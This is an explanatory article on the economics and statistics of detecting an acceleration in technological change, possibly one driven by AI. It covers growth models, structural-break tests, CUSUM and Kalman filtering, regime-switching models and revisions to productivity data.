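# Can an Acceleration of Technological Change Be Detected While It Is Happening?

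## What does it mean for technological change to accelerate?

Technological change is the appearance of new products, machines and methods of production, and their spread through an economy. Economists express its pace as a growth rate, the percentage by which some quantity that depends on technology, such as output per person, rises in a year. An acceleration is a rise in that growth rate. Whether people can recognise an acceleration while they live through it is a question for economic history and statistics. It also matters in practice to anyone who thinks that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause the next one.

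What counts as acceleration depends on the quantity and the period measured. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) compares two records. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no sign of a speed-up. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Davidson relies on the US record for the near future, because its data are more recent and of better quality, and gives the longer world output record more weight for more distant forecasts.

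### Four kinds of change

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its size, so that A(t) = A₀e^(gt), where A₀ is the starting level and g the growth rate. The growth rate can be high or low, but it stays constant, and so does the time the quantity takes to double. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), points out that many people use "exponential" as a synonym for "fast".

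| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7-fold |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2-fold |
| 3% | 23 years | 19-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250-billion-fold |

The last row is Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". In every row, the amount added each year grows. An economy of size 100 that grows at 2 per cent adds 2 in a year, and at size 1,000 it adds 20. The growth rate is the same, so growth has not accelerated, although someone who counts dollars or inventions will see more of them each year and may feel that things are speeding up.

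A one-off jump in the level of productivity is different again. Suppose a new technique makes every worker 20 per cent more productive and then brings no further gains. Growth is higher while the technique spreads, then returns to its old rate, but productivity stays 20 per cent above its old path.

In a lasting step, growth moves from one average rate to another, say from 2 to 3 per cent, and stays there. This is the simplest regime change, a term that covers any lasting move from one average growth rate, or one law of growth, to another. (The economist Robin Hanson's "growth modes" are long periods in which world output doubles at a roughly constant rate, so a passage between two of them is a step of this kind.)

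Finally, the growth rate may keep rising. One example is William Nordhaus's "economic singularity", a point after which information technology makes economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. A common model of such growth makes the rate depend on the level already reached. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman, who has fitted curves to the history of world output, sets the growth rate equal to s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero, in which case the formula gives infinite output at a finite date.

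The finite date arises because, under this law, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. When B = 1 the fraction is one half, a pattern that *A Simple Growth Function* (ThatsMaths, 2013) attributes to world population in the second millennium. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines do the research that doubles the speed of machines. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would then have to fit within four years, the sum of 2 + 1 + ½ + …

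A rising growth rate need not end this way. Ord gives the example of a quantity A whose increase is proportional to A × log A. Its growth rate rises without limit, but A grows as an exponential of an exponential, so it is finite at every date. He also argues that such growth is the normal case wherever progress comes in rounds, each building on the last. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so the curve cannot reach infinity however much each round adds. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, distinguish the two cases as "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions. They add that the infinite case is physically impossible and serves only as a benchmark that real growth might resemble for a while.

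The next table gives values for each of these paths. Every path starts at 100 and grows at first by 2 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The jump and the step come just after year 20. In the double exponential, the growth rate rises by 1 per cent of its value each year. In the hyperbolic path, B is 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates for world output since 10,000 BCE.

| Path | Formula | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 | Year 100 |
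|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | A₀e^(gt) | 149 | 223 | 332 | 495 | 739 |
| Jump of 20% | 1.2 × A₀e^(gt) after the jump | 149 | 267 | 398 | 594 | 887 |
| Step from g = 2% to h = 3% | A₀e^(20g + h(t − 20)) after the step | 149 | 272 | 495 | 903 | 1,644 |
| Rising rate, double exponential | A₀exp[(g/c)(e^(ct) − 1)], c = 1% | 156 | 267 | 518 | 1,160 | 3,108 |
| Rising rate, hyperbolic | A₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/B), T = 100 | 156 | 278 | 625 | 2,500 | infinite |

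At year 40 the four altered paths are within about 4 per cent of one another, although one has already returned to its old growth rate and another will reach infinity in sixty years. Their growth rates at that date only partly distinguish them. Growth is 2 per cent after the jump, 3 per cent after the step, 3.0 per cent on the double exponential and 3.3 per cent on the hyperbola. The jump is easy to identify only because the table makes it sudden. A 20 per cent gain that takes eighteen years to spread adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years, and until it runs out the series looks the same as it would after a lasting step.

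The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. Felten's claim fits the period since 1950, when growth has been roughly exponential, as Christiano grants, but over the longer record the rate has plainly risen. Whether it rose smoothly or in steps is a separate dispute.

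### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth suddenly turns explosive, so acceleration can't be detected by looking for one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) put the objection that no such knee exists to Kurzweil directly.

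If a chart shows exponential growth at a constant rate g up to year T, and is scaled so that the final value touches the top, the curve's height at an earlier year t is e^(−g(T − t)) of the full height. For a given growth rate, this fraction depends only on the number of years before the end of the chart. At 2 per cent growth, the curve is at half height 35 years before the end, whether the chart ends in 1900 or in 2000. The curve therefore always looks steep near the end and flat before that. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* demonstrates this by dividing one exponential series into twenty-year windows. Growth seems to take off after 1915 in one window and after 1935 in the next, although the growth factor is the same throughout.

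Defining the bend precisely, say as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on the page, doesn't help either. For a series that grows at 2 per cent a year, changing the units from dollars to thousands of dollars, with the same spacing on the axes, moves that point by about 345 years.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion, because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log A = log A₀ + gt, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A jump in level then appears as a gap between two parallel lines, a lasting step in the growth rate as a kink, and a continually rising growth rate as a curve that bends upwards throughout. So an upward bend is evidence of acceleration only on a logarithmic scale.

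This works only if the time axis is linear. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly discussed a chart of major events in evolution and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes. Extended to the present, its straight line seemed to place the singularity at "now", and Kelly argued that it would have done the same in Benjamin Franklin's time. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, correctly replied that a line can't be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis. He also conceded the main point, that an exponential looks the same at every point.

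Kurzweil instead defended a claim about consequences. When the early computer network ARPANET doubled repeatedly from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same number of doublings, from 10 million to 80 million, changed how the world works. This is a fair account of why steady growth can feel like a sudden change, but it describes a quantity becoming large enough to matter, which can happen while the growth rate stays constant.

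Kelly also drew a stronger conclusion, that people inside a technological transition cannot perceive it and see it only in retrospect. His argument from charts does not support this. If growth is exponential, there is no turning point to find, even in retrospect. A real change in the growth rate would show on a logarithmic plot, and how soon anyone could detect it there is an empirical question. Kelly's other support is an analogy to cavemen, who he says could not have noticed that they were learning to talk.

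Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth processes that look exponential are in fact S-curves, which level off. On his reading, the "knee" is roughly where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, with only about a tenfold increase still to come. An observer on the early part of an S-curve may therefore mistake the last years of fast growth for the start of even faster growth.

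### Real-time and retrospective estimates

Data on any of these curves arrive late and are later revised. A real-time estimate of the growth rate at a given date uses only the data published by then, while a retrospective estimate also uses later data, including statistical offices' corrections to their first figures. To find a regime change in the data, statisticians look for a structural break, a date at which a model's parameters shift.

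The recognition lag is the time between a regime change and when it can be identified from the available evidence. If growth moves to a higher rate in year 20 and this can first be established from figures published in year 27, the lag is seven years. Federal Reserve economists Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) found in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* that observers at the time had difficulty telling the shifts in American productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s from temporary fluctuations.

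Acting on weaker evidence can shorten the lag, but it produces more false alarms. A false alarm occurs when a test or marker indicates a regime change that has not happened. A marker is any observable quantity whose movement someone proposes as evidence of such a change. The risk of a false alarm grows as a test is repeated. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year and is applied every year to independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within twenty years is 64 per cent.

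### What there is to measure

Nobody observes technological change directly. Output is the broadest substitute measure, but it also rises when there are more workers or when poor countries adopt methods that rich ones already use. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, removes the effect of longer hours and a larger workforce, but it still rises when firms buy more machines of a familiar type.

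Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that as well. It is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × growth in hours)

The capital share and the labour share are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. According to Trammell and Korinek, the capital share in developed countries is about one third and roughly constant over time. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 per cent a year and hours by 1 per cent. Labour productivity then grows by 2 per cent and TFP by 1.3 per cent. If an investment boom raises capital growth to 6 per cent and output growth to 4 per cent, labour productivity growth rises to 3 per cent while TFP growth stays at 1.3 per cent, so the acceleration appears only in labour productivity.

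The performance of a single technology, such as the speed of a computer or the score of an AI system on a test, is quicker to measure than any of these, but it can diverge from all of them. The economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive. Over fifty years, that increase in transistors amounts to growth of about 45 per cent a year, while American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who learned in 1970 how cheap computing was about to become would have predicted that economic growth would continue as before.

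Jones's explanation is that the slowest steps, or weak links, limit the whole process. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. More generally, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that what is essential but hard to improve may hold growth back, however much progress people make elsewhere, an idea that goes back to the economist William Baumol.

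A standard production function makes the limit exact. Trammell and Korinek write output as Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labour, A and B measure how productive technology makes each of them, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. (This B is unrelated to Roodman's exponent.) When ρ is negative, as most estimates suggest, neither capital nor labour can fully replace the other. If ρ is −1 and AK and BL both equal 2, output is 1. Making machines twice as effective raises output to 1.33, making them ten times as effective raises it to 1.82, and making them 100 million times as effective raises it to just under 2. However fast machines improve, even if the improvement accelerates, output never more than doubles until something also makes labour more productive or replaces it.

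Early results in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fit this picture. In key American industries, the paper estimates that the productivity of capital on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The gains from automation have come mainly from moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The economy would then speed up when machines take over enough of the remaining tasks, which may happen long after the machines began to improve faster. An acceleration seen in the technology may therefore show up late in output, or never show up there.

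### Detection at all, and detection in time

Detecting acceleration raises two questions, whether any amount of evidence could distinguish a regime change from steady growth and whether enough evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both for a simplified case in which AI systems improve themselves. Improvements arrive at random moments. Under steady progress their average frequency is constant. Under acceleration each improvement raises that frequency by a fixed proportion, until capability in the model becomes infinite. An ideal observer sees every improvement, knows the original frequency and the size of the possible acceleration, and decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating.

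For a given strength of acceleration, a finite number of improvements is always enough to keep the rates of false positives and false negatives below any chosen level. That number grows as the acceleration weakens, in proportion to ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the frequency per improvement. If the observer cannot assume a minimum strength, no fixed number is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration can go undetected in a record of any length.

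How early an observer can tell whether progress is accelerating depends on the size of each improvement. In Li and colleagues' example, capability at first doubles about every four and a half months. If it advances in steps of 1 per cent, their formula implies that the observer needs roughly 130 improvements for an error rate of 5 per cent, with about 60 per cent of the expected time to the model's end point remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time from start to end is nineteen months, and an observer who decides after the ninth doubling has less than two months of that left.

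Even an observer who recognises the acceleration instantly may have too little time to respond. In the version with doublings, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that standard. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts of AI development. A real observer, who doesn't know the original frequency or the strength of the acceleration, would need more evidence than the observer in their paper.

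## Why is a change in trend hard to detect early?

A change in the average growth rate is hard to detect early because growth also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to the trend. American labour productivity, the usual example, grew by about 3 per cent a year until the mid-1960s, by 1.5 per cent in the 1970s and by nearly 3 per cent again from the late 1990s, according to a smoothed series that Edge and colleagues calculated with hindsight. The standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, was about as large as each of these shifts, so a single year of 3 per cent growth was not unusual under either trend.

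Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but slowly. If each year's growth is independent of the others, the standard error of an average over n years is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth. Suppose σ is 1.5 percentage points and trend growth rises by 1.5 points. After four years the standard error is 0.75 points, so the shift is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. A shift half as large takes sixteen years to reach the same threshold. Both figures assume that the observer knows the old trend exactly and knows when the new one began.

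Quarterly data do little to speed up detection. Kahn and Rich (2003) report in *Tracking the New Economy* that quarterly productivity growth in the post-war United States averaged 2.2 per cent at an annual rate, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The average of four independent quarters still has a standard deviation of 1.95 points, so a year of quarterly figures provides no more information about the trend than one annual figure. The business cycle also makes a change in trend harder to detect, because productivity growth typically falls at the start of a recession and rises in the recovery, and a recovery that lasts several years can look like a new trend.

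### How quickly an estimate should respond

The Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a quantity that changes over time and that observers can measure only with error. In the version that Edge and colleagues use, observed growth is the trend plus a random error with variance σ_ε², and the trend itself changes each year by a random amount with variance σ_ν². Under these assumptions the best estimate follows a simple rule:

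new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (observed growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and λ, the gain, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster attributes to the trend. It depends only on the ratio φ = σ_ν²/σ_ε²:

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

If φ is 0.015, the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the noise, and the gain is 0.115. Suppose a forecaster with this gain estimates the trend at 1.5 per cent when actual growth rises to 3 per cent and, for simplicity, stays at exactly 3. The first surprise is 1.5 points, so the estimate rises by 0.17 to 1.67 per cent. The next surprise is 1.33 points and raises it to 1.83. After five years the estimate is 2.2 per cent, and after ten it is still below 2.6.

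After n years, an estimate with gain λ has missed a fraction (1 − λ)^n of the shift. The table applies this formula to gains close to the three that Edge and colleagues consider. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate around a constant trend, assuming annual noise of 1.5 points.

| Gain per year | Years to recognise half of a shift | Years to recognise 90% | Error from noise alone |
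|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 28 | 0.31 points |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 19 | 0.37 points |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 9 | 0.53 points |

A higher gain shortens the recognition lag but makes the estimate move more often when the trend has not changed. The best compromise depends on how variable the trend is, and there is little evidence on that. Edge and colleagues took their benchmark gain of 0.115 from an earlier study of GDP growth. The confidence intervals around such estimates are very wide, and in one of the studies they cite, the 90 per cent interval includes zero, the value that would mean the trend never changes. They also note that these studies used revised data. First-published figures contain extra errors, so a forecaster who relies on them should probably respond even more slowly.

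Much of the information about a given year's trend comes from later years. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, calculate how uncertainty about a year's trend shrinks as American data accumulate. Once the first figure for that year and all its revisions are in, the variance is still 78 per cent of what it was before any figure was available for TFP, and 67 per cent for output per hour. After twelve more years of data, 36 and 26 per cent of the variance remain, which leaves the margin of error at 60 and 51 per cent of its original size. The real-time estimates also lag the retrospective ones at turning points, most clearly around 2001.

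### How long an alarm takes

The Kalman rule gives an updated estimate every year but no criterion for declaring that the trend has changed. Sequential detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of quality control in factories, provides one. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. For a possible rise in growth, it keeps a running total:

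S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − δ/2)

Here x_t is growth in year t, μ is the old average and δ is the size of the shift the observer is looking for. If the old average is 1.5 per cent and the shift is 1.5 percentage points, the observer subtracts 2.25 from each year's growth and adds the result to a running total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. A year of 3 per cent growth raises the total by 0.75, and a year of 1.5 per cent growth lowers it by up to 0.75. Ordinary years therefore offset scattered good ones, but a long enough run of good years pushes the total past a threshold and triggers the alarm.

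A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ (δ²/2σ²)

and the CUSUM comes close to this limit. If the shift is one standard deviation and the observer accepts one false alarm a century, the formula gives 4.6 ÷ 0.5, or about nine years. The formula is accurate only for very long intervals between false alarms, and for one a century it is too pessimistic about small shifts. A more exact approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, puts the CUSUM's delay at about six years.

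| Size of shift | In points, if σ = 1.5 | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.75 | 37 years | 15 years |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.5 | 9 years | 6 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 3 | 2.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 7.5 | first observation | first observation |

The delay falls steeply as the shift gets larger, because δ is squared in the formula. A shift of five standard deviations can be detected without a running total. An alarm level 2.33 standard deviations above the old average produces one false alarm a century, and growth in the first year of the new regime would exceed it with a probability of more than 99 per cent. A sudden move to Davidson's "explosive" growth of 30 per cent a year would be a shift of far more than five standard deviations. Making false alarms rarer adds comparatively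 little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, making them ten times rarer adds between four and five years.

A gradual rise in the growth rate is harder to detect than a sudden step of the same eventual size. On the hyperbolic path in the previous section, growth starts at 2 per cent and output becomes infinite after a century. If annual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the growth rate takes 43 years to rise by that much. By year 80 it has reached 10 per cent, which is easy to detect. The acceleration therefore stays hidden for most of the period in which growth is still close to normal, then becomes obvious within a few years.

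All these delays assume independent years, a known old average and a known level of noise, so real observers should expect to wait longer.

### Tests for a break at an unknown date

Economists have more often looked for structural breaks in a complete historical record. If the analyst knows the candidate date in advance, the test is simple. Fit one average to the whole record and add up the squared errors, S. Then fit separate averages before and after the date, and add up the squared errors of each part, S₀ and S₁. With n observations, the test statistic is

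W = n × (S − S₀ − S₁)/(S₀ + S₁)

W is large if two averages fit much better than one. In a long record without a break, W exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

Usually, however, analysts choose the date after looking at the data, and the 3.84 threshold is then far too low. Even if nothing has changed, the largest value of W across all dates in the middle 70 per cent of the record will exceed 3.84 about one time in three. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds for this maximum. For a break in a single average, the 5 per cent threshold is nearly 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to records with several breaks.

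Comparing growth before and after an apparent bend in a chart is misleading in the same way as a formal search, because an analyst who picks the year by eye has in effect tried every year. Starting the "new" period at the bottom of a business cycle also exaggerates the improvement. Van Norden (2010) recounts in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* that the economist Ray Fair made this objection to dating the start of America's productivity revival to late 1995. Fair argued that late 1995 was merely a cyclical trough, and that productivity growth adjusted for the cycle hardly improved between 1995 and 1999.

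Andrews's method is seriously limited for studying recent changes, because analysts normally exclude the first and last 15 per cent of the record as possible break dates. An average over only a few observations is too unreliable. On a series that runs from 1947 to 2025, the latest date they can test is around 2014. Van Norden measured the effect of relaxing this rule by simulating 10,000 series without a break, each about 54 years long. With 15 per cent excluded at each end, a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gave them 5.9 per cent of the time. With only 5 per cent excluded at each end, the rate rose to 8.6 per cent. Using a shorter record doesn't solve the problem, because the test still needs enough observations after the break.

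Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used these methods to date changes in the productivity of American durable-goods manufacturing, with monthly data from 1947 to spring 2001. Hansen found strong evidence of a shift in the mid-1990s, although the estimated date was around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. Because Hansen excluded only 5 per cent of the sample at each end, van Norden recalculated the probability of getting such a strong result if there had been no break. It rose from 0.16 to 0.97 per cent, which is still small enough for the finding to hold. Hansen found no break in the early 1970s, although economists generally date a major slowdown to about 1973.

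Results for the wider economy are weaker, even with hindsight. Edge and colleagues applied a related test to annual productivity growth from 1948 to 2003. For American business as a whole, the probability of getting so large a result if there had been no break was about 1 per cent. When they left out farming, it was about 10 per cent, above the usual threshold for statistical significance. One possible explanation is that trend growth drifts instead of jumping between fixed rates, in which case a test for a sharp break would be the wrong test. Luca Benati took this view after finding, in van Norden's account, "surprisingly little" evidence of breaks with the Bai–Perron method.

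### Testing the most recent years

In 2003 Andrews proposed another test for a break near the end of a record. It compares the latest forecast errors with those from earlier periods, rather than estimating a new average from a few observations. Unusually large recent errors count as evidence of a break, so a rise in volatility can also trigger the test even if average growth is unchanged.

Van Norden simulated this test on series that resembled Canadian output per worker, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year before the break. When growth doubled to 2.8 per cent, the test had an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters and a 90 per cent chance after five years. When growth rose only to 2.1 per cent, the test took about five years to reach an even chance of detection. When growth tripled, it took less than a year. These conditions were favourable, because the simulated analyst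 knew the date of the break and had data that would never be revised.

The test was less reliable on real data. Van Norden applied it to each quarterly release of Canadian figures from 1990 to 2009, using only the data available at the time. Most of the apparent breaks came from releases during recessions, and they tended to vanish as new figures arrived. Evidence for a break in early 1999 disappeared completely when statisticians revised the GDP data in May 2002. Other revisions, especially for the 1990s, produced strong evidence of changes that the original figures had not shown. After van Norden allowed for the search over many dates within each release, only early 2001 and late 2008 still stood out.

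That correction does not cover repeating the whole test with every new release. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an analyst who keeps applying a test designed for a single use will, with probability one, eventually detect a break that does not exist. This happens because a running sum of random errors eventually crosses any fixed limit, even when the sum is measured in units of its own standard error.

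Chu and colleagues solve this by comparing new data against a limit that widens over time. The analyst first estimates a relationship over a stable period, then tracks how far later data depart from it. The limit widens just fast enough to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. This is stricter than the CUSUM rule above, which makes false alarms rare but will eventually produce one. In their simulations, the time to detection again depended on the size of the change. A break that comes long after monitoring began is also harder to detect, because the limit is wider by then.

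Monitoring for a change in trend depends on finding a stable period to use as a baseline. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues explicitly assume one for the wide range of tests they study in *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*. For productivity, the choice of period is open to dispute. A baseline of 1950 to 1995, for example, would treat the slowdown of the 1970s as part of normal growth.

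### How a regime-switching model produces a probability

A regime-switching model gives the probability that growth is currently in a high or a low regime. The simplest version has two average growth rates and a fixed chance of moving between them each year. When a new growth figure arrives, the analyst first adjusts the probability to allow for the chance that the regime has just changed. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of the high regime by how many times more likely the new figure is under high growth than under low growth.

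Suppose growth averages 1.5 per cent in the low regime and 3 per cent in the high one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of switching regimes, and the analyst initially gives the high regime a probability of 10 per cent. A year of 3 per cent growth is 1.65 times as likely in the high regime, so it raises the probability to 18 per cent. After four such years in a row the probability is 53 per cent, and it takes nine years to exceed 90 per cent. One year of zero growth after five years at 3 per cent lowers the probability from 65 to 29 per cent.

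That drop could be a mistake if the bad year was only a recession. Kahn and Rich therefore add a second switching process for the business cycle. They also use more than productivity data, because in the standard theory of economic growth, output, pay and consumption per hour worked all follow the same long-run trend. Lorden's formula implies that combining three such series would cut the delay to a third if their noise were independent and equally large. The actual gain is smaller because the series share some errors. For example, Kahn and Rich note that an inaccurate price index would distort all three. They still found the additional series essential, because productivity data alone were not enough to establish a change of regime in the 1990s.

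The probabilities also depend on which regimes the model allows. Van Norden criticises Kahn and Rich's model for assuming that any departure from the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s is a return to the pattern of the 1960s. If growth reached 10 per cent a year, a model with only two regimes, both estimated from past data, would give a near-certain probability of the familiar high regime. Such a model can help decide whether a known kind of growth has returned, but it is poorly suited to recognising a new one. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a model of this kind to put the probability that the American economy is in a high-growth regime at about 40 per cent.

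### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Even without any noise, early data may be unable to show which law of growth is at work. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, starts out growing exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K:

A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here g is the initial growth rate and m is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The exponential that matches its early growth is Ke^(g(t − m)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential shows that when the S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential by the same fraction. At 5 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 5 per cent, and at half the ceiling it is 50 per cent.

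The growth rate is an equally weak signal. It equals g × (1 − f), where g is the initial rate and f is the fraction of the ceiling reached. A technology that began by growing at 40 per cent a year is still growing at 38 per cent when it reaches 5 per cent of its ceiling, and ordinary measurement error can hide the difference. Yet the growth rate will halve in just over four of the original doubling times. An observer who fits a ceiling to such early data must estimate it from a deviation of a few per cent, so small errors in the data can change the estimate enormously, for example from twenty times the current level to a thousand times.

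As the previous section showed, a 20 per cent productivity gain that spreads at an even pace looks like a lasting increase in the growth rate until the spread ends. If adoption follows an S-curve, the same gain at first looks like a growth rate that keeps rising. With adoption initially growing by 30 per cent a year, the gain adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth at 5 per cent adoption, and about 1.4 points ten years later, at half adoption. A statistical test might correctly detect that rise, but the contribution then shrinks.

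### Warning signals before a tipping point

The methods above look for a change after it has begun. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews evidence that some systems show warning signs beforehand. A lake or other ecosystem may recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of each disturbance then last longer, so successive measurements become more alike and their variance rises.

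In a simple model, a fraction a of each deviation from equilibrium carries over to the next period, and new disturbances of constant strength keep arriving. The variance of the system is then proportional to 1/(1 − a²). It roughly quadruples when a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1, where the system no longer returns to equilibrium.

In *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed that with the amounts of data usually available, the common indicators often miss real transitions or signal ones that aren't coming. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, published the same year, they criticised testing the indicators on systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems with no approaching tipping point and selected those that collapsed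 by chance. Their records often showed the supposed warning signals, because a run of disturbances large enough to cause a collapse also tends to raise the variance and make successive values more alike.

Critical slowing down occurs when an existing equilibrium gradually loses its stability. A new technology can raise economic growth without this happening, so the absence of the signal would not be evidence against a coming acceleration. A rise in the signal, the correlation between successive years, would also be hard to establish. With fifty annual observations, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.14 when the true correlation is near zero, and detecting a gradual increase means comparing several such estimates from even shorter periods.

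## Do economic statistics register new technology when it arrives?

Economic statistics usually register a new technology late and incompletely. Statistical offices keep revising their first figures for years, and measures of output leave out much of the value of new and better products. Firms may also take decades to reorganise their work around an invention, so productivity can stay flat even when the figures are accurate.

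### Revised figures

In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown by 0.8 per cent in 1996. A year later its estimate was 1.9 per cent, and by 2007 it was 2.7 per cent. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) attributes the first revision to a new survey of working hours, which lowered estimated growth in hours by 0.6 percentage points, and to a higher estimate of output growth. By subtraction, the higher output estimate accounts for the other 0.5 points.

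In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the economist N. Kundan Kishor attributes the rest of the increase to the treatment of software as investment and to the 1999 benchmark revision of the national accounts. In a benchmark revision, statisticians change definitions and methods and recalculate decades of past figures. Before 1999, they treated software that firms bought as a running cost, like electricity, and subtracted it from output. They then began treating it as a lasting asset, like a machine, so spending on it counted towards output. Because that spending was rising quickly, the new definition raised measured growth.

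Productivity figures are prone to large revisions because productivity growth is a small difference between two larger numbers, the growth of output and the growth of hours worked. If output grows by 3 per cent and hours by 2.2 per cent, productivity grows by 0.8 per cent. Revising output growth up by 0.5 points and hours growth down by 0.6 points more than doubles that figure. The full revision for 1996 was 1.9 points, larger than the trend shift of about 1.5 points that economists were trying to detect.

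Jorgenson and colleagues calculate that the first ten estimates for 1996 had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, which they consider typical of other years. By 2007 revisions had gone from usually upward to usually downward, so observers can't assume that first figures are too low. Revisions still influence judgements about the trend. In 2025 the Cleveland Fed reported a 40 per cent probability of high growth, a figure that depended heavily on a 2024 revision of the national accounts.

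However, economists change their minds about past trends mainly for reasons other than better data. Goto and colleagues cite the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of underlying TFP growth in 2010, which exclude the effects of the business cycle. The office first estimated 1.2 per cent, later lowered this to 0.6 per cent, and in 2021 raised it to 3 per cent. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed near 3 per cent throughout. The estimates changed because the office revised its view of how much of that growth was a temporary recovery, a question that no correction to the 2010 data could have settled.

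### The price of light

Even a fully revised figure can leave out improvements in the quality of what people buy. Statisticians estimate "real" output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index doesn't account for an improvement in quality, it overstates inflation, and the resulting estimate of growth is too low.

Economic statistics most easily miss a new technology when it replaces an old one. Suppose a candle costs $1 and gives 100 units of light, and a new lamp costs $2 and gives 1,000. When a household switches to the lamp, the cost of 100 units falls from $1 to 20 cents. But an index that tracks the price of candles, and then the price of lamps once people buy them, records no change, because neither price has moved. The household's recorded consumption only doubles, although it uses ten times as much light. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes the same problem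 with travel, where an index must compare a ship ticket with a ticket for a faster aeroplane.

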